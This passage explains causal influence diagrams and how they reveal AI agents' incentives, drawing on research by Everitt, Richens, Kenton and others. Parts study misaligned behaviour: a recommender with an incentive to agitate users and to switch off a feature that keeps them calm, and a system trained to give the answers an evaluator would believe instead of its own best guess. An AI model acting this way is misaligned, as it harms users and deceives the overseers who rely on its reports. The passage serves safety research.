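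Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the system leaves opinions alone. If calm users clicked on political posts with probability 0.4, the redesigned algorithm would still show those posts and agitate people. To cover such cases, Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), defines impact incentives, which include effects that don't increase the agent's utility.

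### Limits of the method

Other researchers took up the framework quickly. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work that has used the framework and its multi-agent extension to model honesty, deception, manipulation and reward tampering. The 2019 and 2021 papers openly state the framework's limits.

Applying the tests requires knowing the causal graph. Developers know part of it because they choose the system's inputs and objective, but they don't choose how posts affect opinions or how race affects schooling. If they are unsure of the graph, they can repeat the analysis for several possible ones. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw the diagram and revise it as they act, but an agent's diagram can also be wrong.

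The tests don't measure the strength of an incentive, and they can flag one that isn't there. Everitt and colleagues responded to the second problem by citing Meek's 1995 result that almost all probability distributions make two variables dependent if the graph allows it. They thought the result could probably be adapted to incentives, but this won't work for every incentive. The driller's report, for example, never changes the decision if its accuracy is anywhere from 50 to 55 per cent, so it has no response incentive in that range.

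Causal relationships that change are also hard to represent in a graph. In Armstrong's coin toss, for example, heads and tails remove different arrows, so the 2019 paper uses a separate diagram for each. A decision tree would represent this more easily, as with other asymmetric problems.

The results cover a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long task. Analysts can also fix the policies for later decisions and treat those decisions as chance nodes. However, researchers still have no complete graphical test for which observations matter when there are several separate decisions, as Carey's thesis shows.

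*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that these diagrams model one agent in an otherwise random environment, while real systems deal with people and other AI systems. A chance node can represent a person's behaviour, but only if that behaviour follows a fixed rule. If users of the content recommender learn what it does and change how they click, the analyst needs a diagram with more than one decision maker.

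## Why incentives cannot be defined from probabilities alone

A driller can solve the reversed diagram as well as the original, but anyone who wants to read incentives from a diagram needs all its arrows to be causal. Everitt and colleagues show why in an appendix to their 2021 paper, using two pairs of small diagrams. Their examples support an argument in three steps:

1. The best policy and the value of information depend only on how probable each outcome is under each policy.
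2. Two diagrams can agree on all these probabilities and still differ in their incentives.
3. So no definition that uses only these probabilities can capture incentives.

The conclusion follows because such a definition must give the same answer for any two diagrams with the same probabilities.

### What probabilities are enough for

Finding the best policy requires the probability of each outcome with the decision held fixed. The reversed drilling diagram has the same probabilities as the original, so its best policy has the same expected value, 38.2. The value of information is the difference between the best expected values with and without that information, so the report is worth 27.2 in either diagram. Everitt and colleagues accordingly state that their results on the value of information don't need a causal diagram.

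The one exception, which came up with the clairvoyant and the oil strike, is that nobody can observe a variable before making a decision that affects it. In the earlier bet on a fair coin, a diagram with no arrow from Bet to Win has the right probabilities. Suppose a bet on heads wins 3 or loses 2, while a bet on tails wins or loses 1. The better bet is heads, with an expected payoff of 0.5. If an analyst adds an arrow from Win to Bet, the solver will calculate that foreknowledge of winning raises the expected payoff to 1, by betting on heads before a win and on tails before a loss. But no such foreknowledge can exist, because whether the person wins depends on the bet.

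The 1994 definition of a causal influence diagram prevents this mistake by requiring an arrow from Bet to Win. The first step of the argument therefore holds for any diagram that is causal in that sense, including all the diagrams in the pairs below.

### A variable that copies the decision

Suppose an agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and a variable X always equals D. In one diagram, utility is X + D, so both X and D have arrows into Utility. In another, utility is 2D, so only D does.

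| | Utility = X + D | Utility = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent chooses 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent chooses 1 and someone sets X to 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every policy, including a random one, produces the same data in both diagrams. Only the intervention do(X = 0) separates them.

The agent's best choice is 1 in both diagrams. Suppose the agent chooses 1, but X takes the value it would have had after a choice of 0. In the diagram where utility is X + D, utility would fall from 2 to 1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In the diagram where utility is 2D, utility would stay at 2, so the agent has no such incentive.

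Everitt and colleagues add that X has a positive value of control when utility is X + D. That is true only if X can be greater than 1. If X can only be 0 or 1, the agent already gets the maximum utility of 2. If X could also be 2, setting it to 2 would raise utility to 3, so control would be worth 1. If utility were 2D instead, controlling X would still be worth nothing.

Both diagrams are causal in the 1994 sense, which requires that no decision can change a variable without changing one of that variable's parents. D is a parent of both X and Utility, so both diagrams meet this requirement. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) summarizes it as a rule that anything a decision affects must be a descendant of that decision. This rule covers the effects of decisions, but it doesn't determine whether one of those effects influences another.

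Both diagrams are also in canonical form, because X and Utility are deterministic functions of the decision. So even a model that can be used to answer Heckerman and Shachter's counterfactual questions may give the wrong incentives.

### The same problem with noise

Exact copies are rare, and one might hope that some randomness would reveal the right diagram. The content recommender shows that this doesn't always work. The click rates are as before: 0.3 for calm users and 0.4 for agitated ones on neutral posts, and 0.2 and 0.5 on political posts. Suppose now that neutral posts leave 10 per cent of users agitated and political posts leave 90 per cent agitated. The company then sees these frequencies:

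| | Neutral posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Agitated, clicks | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Agitated, doesn't click | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Calm, clicks | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Calm, doesn't click | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| All clicks | 0.31 | 0.47 |

We calculated these numbers from a diagram with an arrow from Mood to Clicks, but one with that arrow reversed fits them equally well. In the reversed diagram, some users become agitated when they read what they clicked on. After a political post, a user who clicks is agitated with probability 0.45 / 0.47 = 0.96, and a user who doesn't click is agitated with probability 0.45 / 0.53 = 0.85. Both diagrams have arrows from Posts to Mood and Clicks, so both are causal in the 1994 sense.

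The algorithm's best policy is to show political posts, which get 0.47 clicks each on average. When mood affects clicks, political posts would get only 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23 if users' moods were what they would have been after neutral posts, so the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on mood. When clicks affect mood instead, changing the mood leaves clicks at 0.47, so the algorithm has no such incentive.

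The company couldn't settle this by showing each kind of post to randomly chosen users, because the table already gives the results of that experiment. It could rule out an effect of clicks on mood by measuring mood before users click, but that relies on knowing that effects don't come before their causes. An interest in politics might still explain both the mood and the click.

### What the driller responds to

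The second pair in the appendix reverses an arrow between two chance variables. X copies Y in one diagram and Y copies X in the other, and utility is X + D in both. The diagrams differ in the value of controlling Y. If Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, setting it to 1 raises the best expected utility from 1.5 to 2 when X copies Y, but leaves it at 1.5 when Y copies X.

Everitt and colleagues also use this pair to show that one diagram can allow a response incentive on Y and the other does not. With their numbers, though, the agent should always choose D = 1, so it has no reason to respond to anything. The drilling problem is a clearer example because its best policy depends on an observation.

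Suppose someone secretly changes what is in the rock before the seismic survey, and the driller still drills whenever the report is positive. The two drilling diagrams predict the following.

| | Oil → Report | Report → Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | Drills at 38% of sites | Drills at 38% of sites |
| Someone puts oil in every site | Drills at 80% | Drills at 38% |
| Someone removes all the oil | Drills at 20% | Drills at 38% |

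Oil has a response incentive in the original diagram but not in the reversed one, where no path leads from Oil to Drill. Yet both diagrams are causal in the 1994 sense, because drilling changes neither the oil nor the report.

The tampering has to be secret because a driller who knew about it would choose a new policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that a response incentive concerns changes made after the agent has chosen a policy. The value of control, by contrast, assumes that the agent knows about the change and adapts to it.

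Even with a diagram in canonical form, we can't work out whether the driller would have drilled if there had been no oil. Canonical form covers only the effects of the decision, such as what the driller would have earned by leaving a site alone. The structural causal influence models of Carey and colleagues therefore also have functions for variables that the decision can't affect.

### Means and side effects

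A sceptic could object that this argument is circular because the definitions of the incentives are already causal. On the sceptic's view, two recommenders that show the same posts to the same users could be said to have the same incentives.

Two causal models can fit the same data but predict different behavior after a change. Suppose the designers add a feature that keeps every user calm, then retrain the algorithm. If mood affects clicks, political posts now average 0.2 clicks and neutral posts 0.3, so the algorithm switches to neutral posts. If clicks affect mood, political posts still average 0.47 clicks and neutral posts 0.31, so the algorithm keeps showing political posts. The designers can't predict which will happen from their existing data, however much they have.

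In the first case, an algorithm that could turn the feature off would also have a reason to do so, because it would gain 0.47 − 0.3 = 0.17 clicks per post. If clicks affect mood, it would gain nothing by turning it off.

Agitation is a means of getting clicks if mood affects clicks; otherwise it is only a side effect. The concept of an instrumental control incentive distinguishes these cases. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect a variable in a particular way even though there is no such incentive on it, because the variable has no effect on utility.

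Side effects can harm people too, but they need a different remedy. If agitation is a means, the designers can reward predicted clicks instead of actual ones, so that agitating users no longer increases the reward. This doesn't help if agitation is a side effect, because the reward already doesn't depend on mood. The designers would then have to penalise the algorithm for agitating users or restrict the posts it can show.

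The incentive also covers some effects that aren't means, such as the harms in the trolley problem that lower the agent's own utility. Everitt and colleagues describe a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which asks whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. If mood affects clicks, a recommender that couldn't change users' calm mood would switch to neutral posts. The agent with utility X + D would still choose 1 if X were fixed, so its influence on X raises its utility but doesn't explain its choice. This test also depends on what happens when someone cuts a causal link, so it needs more than the original probabilities.

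The sceptic is right about a system that nobody will ever modify and whose environment never changes, because a complete record of its behaviour is enough to predict what it will do.

### Probabilities, interventions and counterfactuals

We can sort the concepts by the kind of knowledge they require.

| Concept | What we need to know |
|---|---|
| Best policy, value of information | How probable each outcome is for each decision |
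| Value of control | How probable each outcome is after someone sets the variable |
| Response incentive, instrumental control incentive | What would have happened in the same circumstances if something had been different |

The value of control can be defined from interventional probabilities alone, even though the agent may set the variable by a rule instead of fixing it at a single value. An experimenter could observe the variable's parents, set the variable as the rule requires, and record the resulting utility. The reversed drilling diagram gave the wrong value for a forged report because its probabilities for this kind of experiment were wrong.

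Determining whether there is a response incentive can require more information than any such experiment provides. For example, suppose a machine tosses a fair coin out of sight and then displays it. A player sees the displayed side and wins by naming it. The machine has a switch. In one version, the machine turns the coin over before displaying it if the switch is on. In another, the switch does nothing.

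Both versions display heads half the time, whatever the position of the switch, and the player always names the displayed side. No experiment on the switch, the display and the player's answer can distinguish the two versions. But when the switch is connected, the player would have given the opposite answer on any given toss if the switch had been in the other position. The switch therefore has a response incentive only in the connected version.

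If an analyst could see the coin before the machine displayed it, the hidden toss could have its own node, and an experiment would distinguish the two versions. Experiments are already enough in the drilling problem, because adding or removing oil changes how often the driller drills, which proves that the driller responds to the oil.

### Calculating the incentive from experiments

The instrumental control incentive also involves a counterfactual, but it compares averages, which are easier to find. Carey and colleagues point out that it corresponds to a natural indirect effect, the statistical term for the part of an action's effect that passes through a particular variable.

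The difficulty is that the calculation combines two situations. For the recommender, it takes a user's mood from a world with neutral posts and then asks whether that user would click on a political post in that mood. No single trial shows both. If the noise terms are independent, however, we can often combine the results of separate experiments:

E[U(X(d)) | k] = Σₓ P(X = x | do(D = d), k) × E[U | do(D = d*, X = x), k]

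Here k is what the agent observes, d* is the choice its policy makes after observing k, and d is the alternative. In one experiment, users see neutral posts, and 10 per cent of them become agitated. In another, users see political posts while the experimenter sets their mood, and the click rates are 0.5 for agitated users and 0.2 for the others. The formula then gives 0.23, as before.

This works if X and the utility have no common causes apart from the decision and what the agent observes. It also works with other common causes that the decision can't affect, such as the user's age, if we apply the formula separately for each age and average the results.

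Independent noise is not enough if the decision affects a common cause. Suppose the choice of posts changes how long people stay on the site, which affects both their mood and their clicks. We would then need to know how long the same user would have stayed if shown each kind of post, which we can't learn from separate experiments.

### Are counterfactuals testable?

The formula assumes that noise terms are independent, an assumption Richardson and Robins reject as untestable. For the recommender, this means that a user's mood after neutral posts gives no information about whether that user, in a given mood, would click on a political post.

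Their objection matters most for the size of the effect. Whether there is an incentive may not depend on the assumption. In the experiments, 20 per cent of users would click on a political post if calm, and 90 per cent would be calm after neutral posts, so between 10 and 20 per cent of users must be in both groups. The remaining 10 per cent would be agitated after neutral posts, and anywhere from none to all of them might click on a political post in that state. The counterfactual click rate must therefore be between 0.10 and 0.30. The actual rate is 0.47, so the incentive exists however the noise terms are related.

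Researchers can also test such claims on simulated users by rerunning the simulation with the same random numbers and changing only one variable. Everitt and colleagues offer another way to think about the instrumental control incentive, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy acts only through the variable in question, and the other acts through all other paths. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility. Engineers can test this with an ordinary experiment if they can separate the two effects. With real users, they may have no way to let one set of posts determine the mood and another determine the clicks.

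The objection succeeds for the machine with the switch unless someone can observe the hidden toss. People who accept only testable claims could use a weaker definition, under which a policy responds to a variable if setting that variable changes the probability of some decision. Under this definition, the driller still responds to oil, but the player doesn't respond to the switch. The definition still needs interventions, so it doesn't define incentives from probabilities alone.

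### Whose decisions count?

Heckerman and Shachter might object that "cause" has no meaning until we say which decisions we are considering. In 1994 they argued that recognising a cause has no benefit unless we can intervene.

But someone who wants to predict the driller must also consider interventions outside the driller's own options, such as a rival tampering with the rock or the report. Similarly, a user might press an AI system's shutdown button, or a designer might change what the system sees. A diagram that is causal only with respect to the agent's decision doesn't represent the effects of these interventions.

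Heckerman and Shachter's own theory shows how to add it using set decisions, which work like intervention variables. They prove that if a diagram is causal in their 1994 sense, has no superfluous arrows, and has a set decision for every chance variable with children, then each variable's parents are its causes. The reversed drilling diagram fails their test once Oil and Report have set decisions. Their definition and the newer one therefore agree once the diagram includes enough interventions.

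The objection still applies when it is unclear what an intervention would be. The grade predictor can have a response incentive on race, but "if the applicant's race had been different" could refer to ancestry, to how other people treat the applicant, or to where the family lives. These changes might have different effects on which school the applicant attends. An analyst should specify which of them the race node represents before drawing conclusions about fairness.

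### Incentives for job applicants

Research on how people respond to algorithms supports the same conclusion. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who know this will contribute more. The company has encouraged them to improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but only to game the test if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more.

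Suppose half of applicants are skilled, half contribute, and 80 per cent of those who contribute are skilled. If everybody starts contributing, the share of skilled applicants rises from 50 to 80 per cent if contributions cause skill, and stays at 50 per cent if skill causes contributions. The company's records from before the change would be the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a procedure can always find a screening rule that makes people improve, or report that none exists. For any two variables joined by an arrow of unknown direction, the procedure can be used to look for a rule that improves one when people can change the other without loss but would lose by changing anything else. If such a rule exists, the arrow runs from the variable people can change to the one that improves; otherwise, it runs the other way. Using the procedure once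 per arrow determines every direction in the graph, which observational data generally can't do. So anyone who can reliably design incentives for improvement must already have causal knowledge.

The proof assumes that people can always raise the average of an effect by changing its cause. This can fail, for example, if the effect is the cause multiplied by a random number that averages zero. The direction of the arrows also isn't enough to predict what applicants will do, because they consider how hard each change is to make. A company might reward a test score, which doesn't cause skill, and still encourage applicants to improve if studying makes the score easier to raise.

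Miller and colleagues study incentives for the people facing an algorithm, whereas Everitt and colleagues study the incentives of the algorithm itself. The pairs in their appendix show that probabilities don't determine an agent's incentives. An extension of Miller and colleagues' result would go further and show that anyone who knew the agent's incentives could recover the causal arrows, though Everitt and colleagues leave open which kinds of incentive it would cover. Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives can still be designed despite their theorem. A company that doesn't know which way an arrow points can run an experiment, such as paying some programmers to contribute and then testing their skill.

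## Where the causal diagram comes from and what a decision node stands for, 2022 to 2026

Everitt and colleagues' tests for incentives start from a finished diagram, in which someone has already chosen the decision node and the direction of every arrow. Those choices can be hard to make. Some AI systems, for example, have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the tests because someone could reasonably draw such a system with the critic as the only agent. No path from the critic's decision to its utility would then pass through the state of the world, so the test would find no instrumental control incentive on the world, even though engineers train the whole system to influence it.

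### Finding the decision by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces the modeller's judgement with experiments. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

To test for adaptation, they give every variable a second node for its mechanism, the rule that sets its probabilities given its parents. In the drilling problem, Oil's mechanism is the probability of 0.3, Report's is the survey's accuracy, and Drill's is the driller's policy. Mechanism nodes resemble intervention variables, but a mechanism node can also have an arrow to another mechanism node. An arrow from Report's mechanism to Drill's means that the driller would change policy on learning that the survey had become less accurate.

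Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which steps left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. An experimenter who sees only three variables, Step, Position and Cheese (whether the mouse gets it), can find the decision like this:

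1. Vary one variable or mechanism at a time, hold all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow if that one changes. This gives Step → Position → Cheese. The mouse also starts stepping left if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice usually carries it the wrong way. The mechanisms of Cheese and Position therefore both have arrows into the mechanism of Step.
2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the chance of cheese is the same on both sides, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so Position mattered only as a means. Cheese has no further effects to remove, and the mouse still adapts to changes in its mechanism, so Cheese is a utility.
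3. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its steps bring about. If Position no longer depends on Step, the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is. Step is therefore a decision.

The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, for instance over many trials. Moving the mouse once, without warning, is an ordinary intervention on Position and does not change its policy.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can give any variable any mechanism. They also exclude separate agents with the same utility. If a robot and a person share a goal, the procedure labels them as one agent.

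The answer also depends on where the experimenter draws the system's boundary and which variables they include. If a heater began to cool the room, an installed thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent on this definition. Its designers would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. A trained AI policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent either, but the training process is. If the experimenter leaves out the variable Cheese, the procedure labels Position as the utility.

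*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the mouse counts as an agent in a model with mechanism nodes but not in essentially the same model without them. It also argues for a measure of degree instead of a yes-or-no answer. The second objection seems more serious, since a real system may adapt to some changes and miss others.

### One diagram, two recommenders

Mechanism nodes also revealed an ambiguity in the redesigned content recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. In the earlier example, the algorithm chooses political posts only because they agitate users. If engineers train the predictor on ordinary records and political posts then stop agitating users, a retrained predictor would predict fewer clicks for those posts, and the algorithm would switch to neutral ones.

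This recommender adapts to how its posts change people, which the redesign was meant to prevent. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues had a different kind of predictor in mind, but the same diagram fits both kinds. They conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only when decisions are the only nodes whose mechanisms depend on other mechanisms.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) starts instead with an incentive that designers want to build into a personal AI assistant. It, too, judges an incentive by whether it changes behaviour, and disregards any that never enters the assistant's decision problem.

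### What a robust agent must have learned

Experimenting on every mechanism is rarely practical. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a sufficiently adaptable agent must already have learned the arrows of the causal diagram, and that an outsider could recover them from the agent's choices.

In the drilling problem, suppose someone drains a random share q of all sites, and the driller knows q but not which sites were drained. After a positive report, drilling is worthwhile as long as 200 × P(oil, positive) exceeds 70 × P(no oil, positive). The value of q at which a good driller gives up depends on the direction of the arrow.

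| | Oil → Report | Report → Oil |
|---|---|---|
| P(oil, positive) | 0.24(1 − q) | 0.24(1 − q) |
| P(no oil, positive) | 0.14(1 − q) + 0.2q | 0.14(1 − q) + 0.38q |
| The driller gives up when q reaches | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Most drained sites give a negative reading if the oil affects the report, so a positive reading is still fairly good evidence of oil, whereas draining a site doesn't change its reading if the report affects the oil. An outsider who knows the payoffs can therefore infer the direction of the arrow, as well as the probabilities, from the value of q at which the driller stops drilling. Without a report, the driller stops when q reaches 0.136. The chance of oil at that point must equal the break-even value of 70 / 270, so the original chance must have been 0.3.

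Richens and Everitt show that, from optimal policies under enough such changes, one can reconstruct the whole causal graph upstream of the utility, with its probabilities. This includes variables that the agent never observes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak arrows. For small shortfalls in utility, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem has several conditions:

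- There is one decision, and it doesn't affect the utility by way of the environment.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. A driller who should always drill would reveal nothing.
- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions, which change a variable without reference to any other, and knows which mixture applies.
- The outsider knows the utility function.

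Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" diagrams, because exact coincidences can hide a variable, such as one that changes how widely payoffs vary but not their average.

Here, "learned" means only that the agent's policies for all the changes, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. The agent needn't store a graph or reason with one. No real system performs well under every change, but Richens and Everitt expect a less robust agent to have learned part of the graph.

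The theorem also implies a limit on what training can achieve. A driller who has seen only ordinary sites can't know whether to give up at 59 or 73 per cent, because both diagrams fit the records. Learning to cope with drained sites requires an experiment or some other source of causal knowledge.

The first condition excludes most robots and vehicles, because their actions affect their environment. A self-driving car, for example, changes the traffic it then has to drive through. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals, rather than agents that can cope with many changes. This result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, because they can act optimally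 without learning how their actions change the environment.

### A predictor who knows the policy

A decision node works like an intervention variable without an idle setting, so choosing an act cuts that act off from its usual causes. This is a problem when somebody has predicted the choice.

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if they predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

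No standard causal influence diagram represents this. Without an arrow between Choice and Prediction, the prediction is equally probable whatever the agent chooses, so the probability tables can't represent the predictor's accuracy. An arrow from Choice to Prediction could represent the 99 per cent accuracy, but it wouldn't be causal, because choosing now can't change a past prediction. An arrow from Prediction to Choice would be an information arc, which would mean that the agent sees the prediction before choosing, and it doesn't. An arrow into Choice from the agent's predisposition would likewise mean that the agent observes its predisposition and can choose freely in response.

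MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, solve this with mechanism nodes. The agent's policy has an arrow to Choice and another to the mechanism of Prediction, and every arrow is causal. An analyst can then intervene in two places:

- Setting Choice cuts the arrow from the policy and leaves the prediction as it was. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, whatever is in the opaque one.
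- Setting the policy changes the prediction too. A policy of taking one box earns 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and a policy of taking both earns 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so it uses the first calculation. Evidential decision theory instead treats the choice as an observation. Choosing one box is evidence of a one-box policy, and therefore of a full box. All three calculations give 38.2 for the driller, because nobody reacts to the driller's policy.

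Two variants distinguish the theories further. In one, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. In the other, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy that runs the same code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

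| Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the act (evidential) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Set the act (causal) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Set one's own policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| Set the policy of every copy (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

When the boxes are transparent, people who would take both on seeing the million average $11,000, because they rarely see it. People whose policy is to leave the $1,000 whenever the million is there average $990,010, even though taking both looks obviously right to someone who can see the million.

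This variant also shows why the prediction has to depend on the policy instead of the act. The agent sees the result of the prediction before acting, so a prediction that depended on the act would create a cycle. Such a prediction would also be wrong every time for an agent who took one box exactly when the million was missing.

The last row of the table requires a different notion of cause, in which changing what an agent's code does also changes what every copy of that code does. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover such effects by experiment.

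Whether the predictor responds to the policy is a factual question that accuracy alone doesn't settle. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which theory a government should teach people if it wants them to do well on average. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a "both boxes" prediction if people learn causal instead of evidential theory. Learning causal theory gains them $1,000 but costs them an average of Δ × $1 million, so it does better only if Δ is below 0.001. A predictor who relied only on age, sex and education could be very accurate, but teaching people a new theory wouldn't change these, so Δ would be zero. If the predictor could read people's reasoning, evidential theory would do far better.

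Everitt and colleagues' incentive tests assume an agent that uses causal decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues expect agents that follow other theories to have different incentives, and suggest using mechanism nodes to analyse them.

### Training a system to report what it knows

Even if a capable system has learned how its environment works, it may not report this truthfully. The causal world model theorem assumes that the agent's utility function is known, but training may give the agent a different goal from the one its developers intended.

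*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse this problem. In one example, engineers train a system to say whether code is correct, and an evaluator rewards the answers that the evaluator believes. The evaluator is always right about the training code but would miss subtle faults in harder code. A system that gives its own best guess and one that gives the answer the evaluator would believe therefore earn the same reward during training, and their answers differ only on the harder code.

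Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce the second kind of system if the method does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn to predict them, every fully capable system will reproduce the evaluator's judgements.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. The result about learnable mistakes also depends on the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, and they regard Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension as only partial.

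Their abstract describes the main result as a limit on any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour. The theorem is narrower, because it applies only when the training favours no capable system over another. It would not cover a method that favoured honest systems, perhaps by inspecting their internal workings. The theorem also doesn't give the probability of the bad outcome.

### Utilities that fit the causal graph

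Analysts have usually let the decision maker say what the utility depends on. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that the causal graph should often constrain the answer. Vassend defines the value of x given y as u(x, y) − u(y), the amount that x adds once y is in place, and proposes that, given a variable's direct effects, the value it adds may depend only on its causes.

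For example, suppose the graph is Oil → Strike ← Drill, a strike is worth 270 to the driller, and drilling costs 70. Drilling is then worth 200 if there is oil and −70 if there is none. But once we know whether there is a strike, drilling subtracts 70 whether or not there is oil, as the condition requires.

If an analyst left out Strike, Drill would have no effects in the graph, and the condition would wrongly make the value of drilling independent of the oil. Vassend therefore requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two of its variables.

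The condition follows from three premises:

- Given a variable's direct effects, its more distant effects don't change the value it adds.
- An intervention leaves utilities unchanged in any part of the graph that it doesn't alter.
- The value of an intervention depends only on its effects and on whatever influences them.

The last premise comes from causal decision theory, so someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may reject it. Vassend replies that the premises are sufficient but not necessary, and that the condition is also compatible with other views of value.

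The condition mirrors the usual link between causes and probabilities, and its graphical test is d-separation with every arrow reversed. Under this condition, the analyst draws a utility node for each variable that matters for its own sake, with arrows into the node from that variable and its direct effects. The driller's diagram has one utility node for the 270 and another for the cost of 70, and the two add up to the original payoffs. If the analyst later revises the causal graph, only variables whose direct effects have changed need new utilities.

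Some ordinary preferences seem to violate the condition. A collector may value two matching vases at more than the sum of their separate values, although neither vase affects the other. An analyst could make the condition hold again by adding a shared effect, such as the pleasure of seeing the vases together. But if analysts can always add such an effect, the condition may not rule out any preferences.
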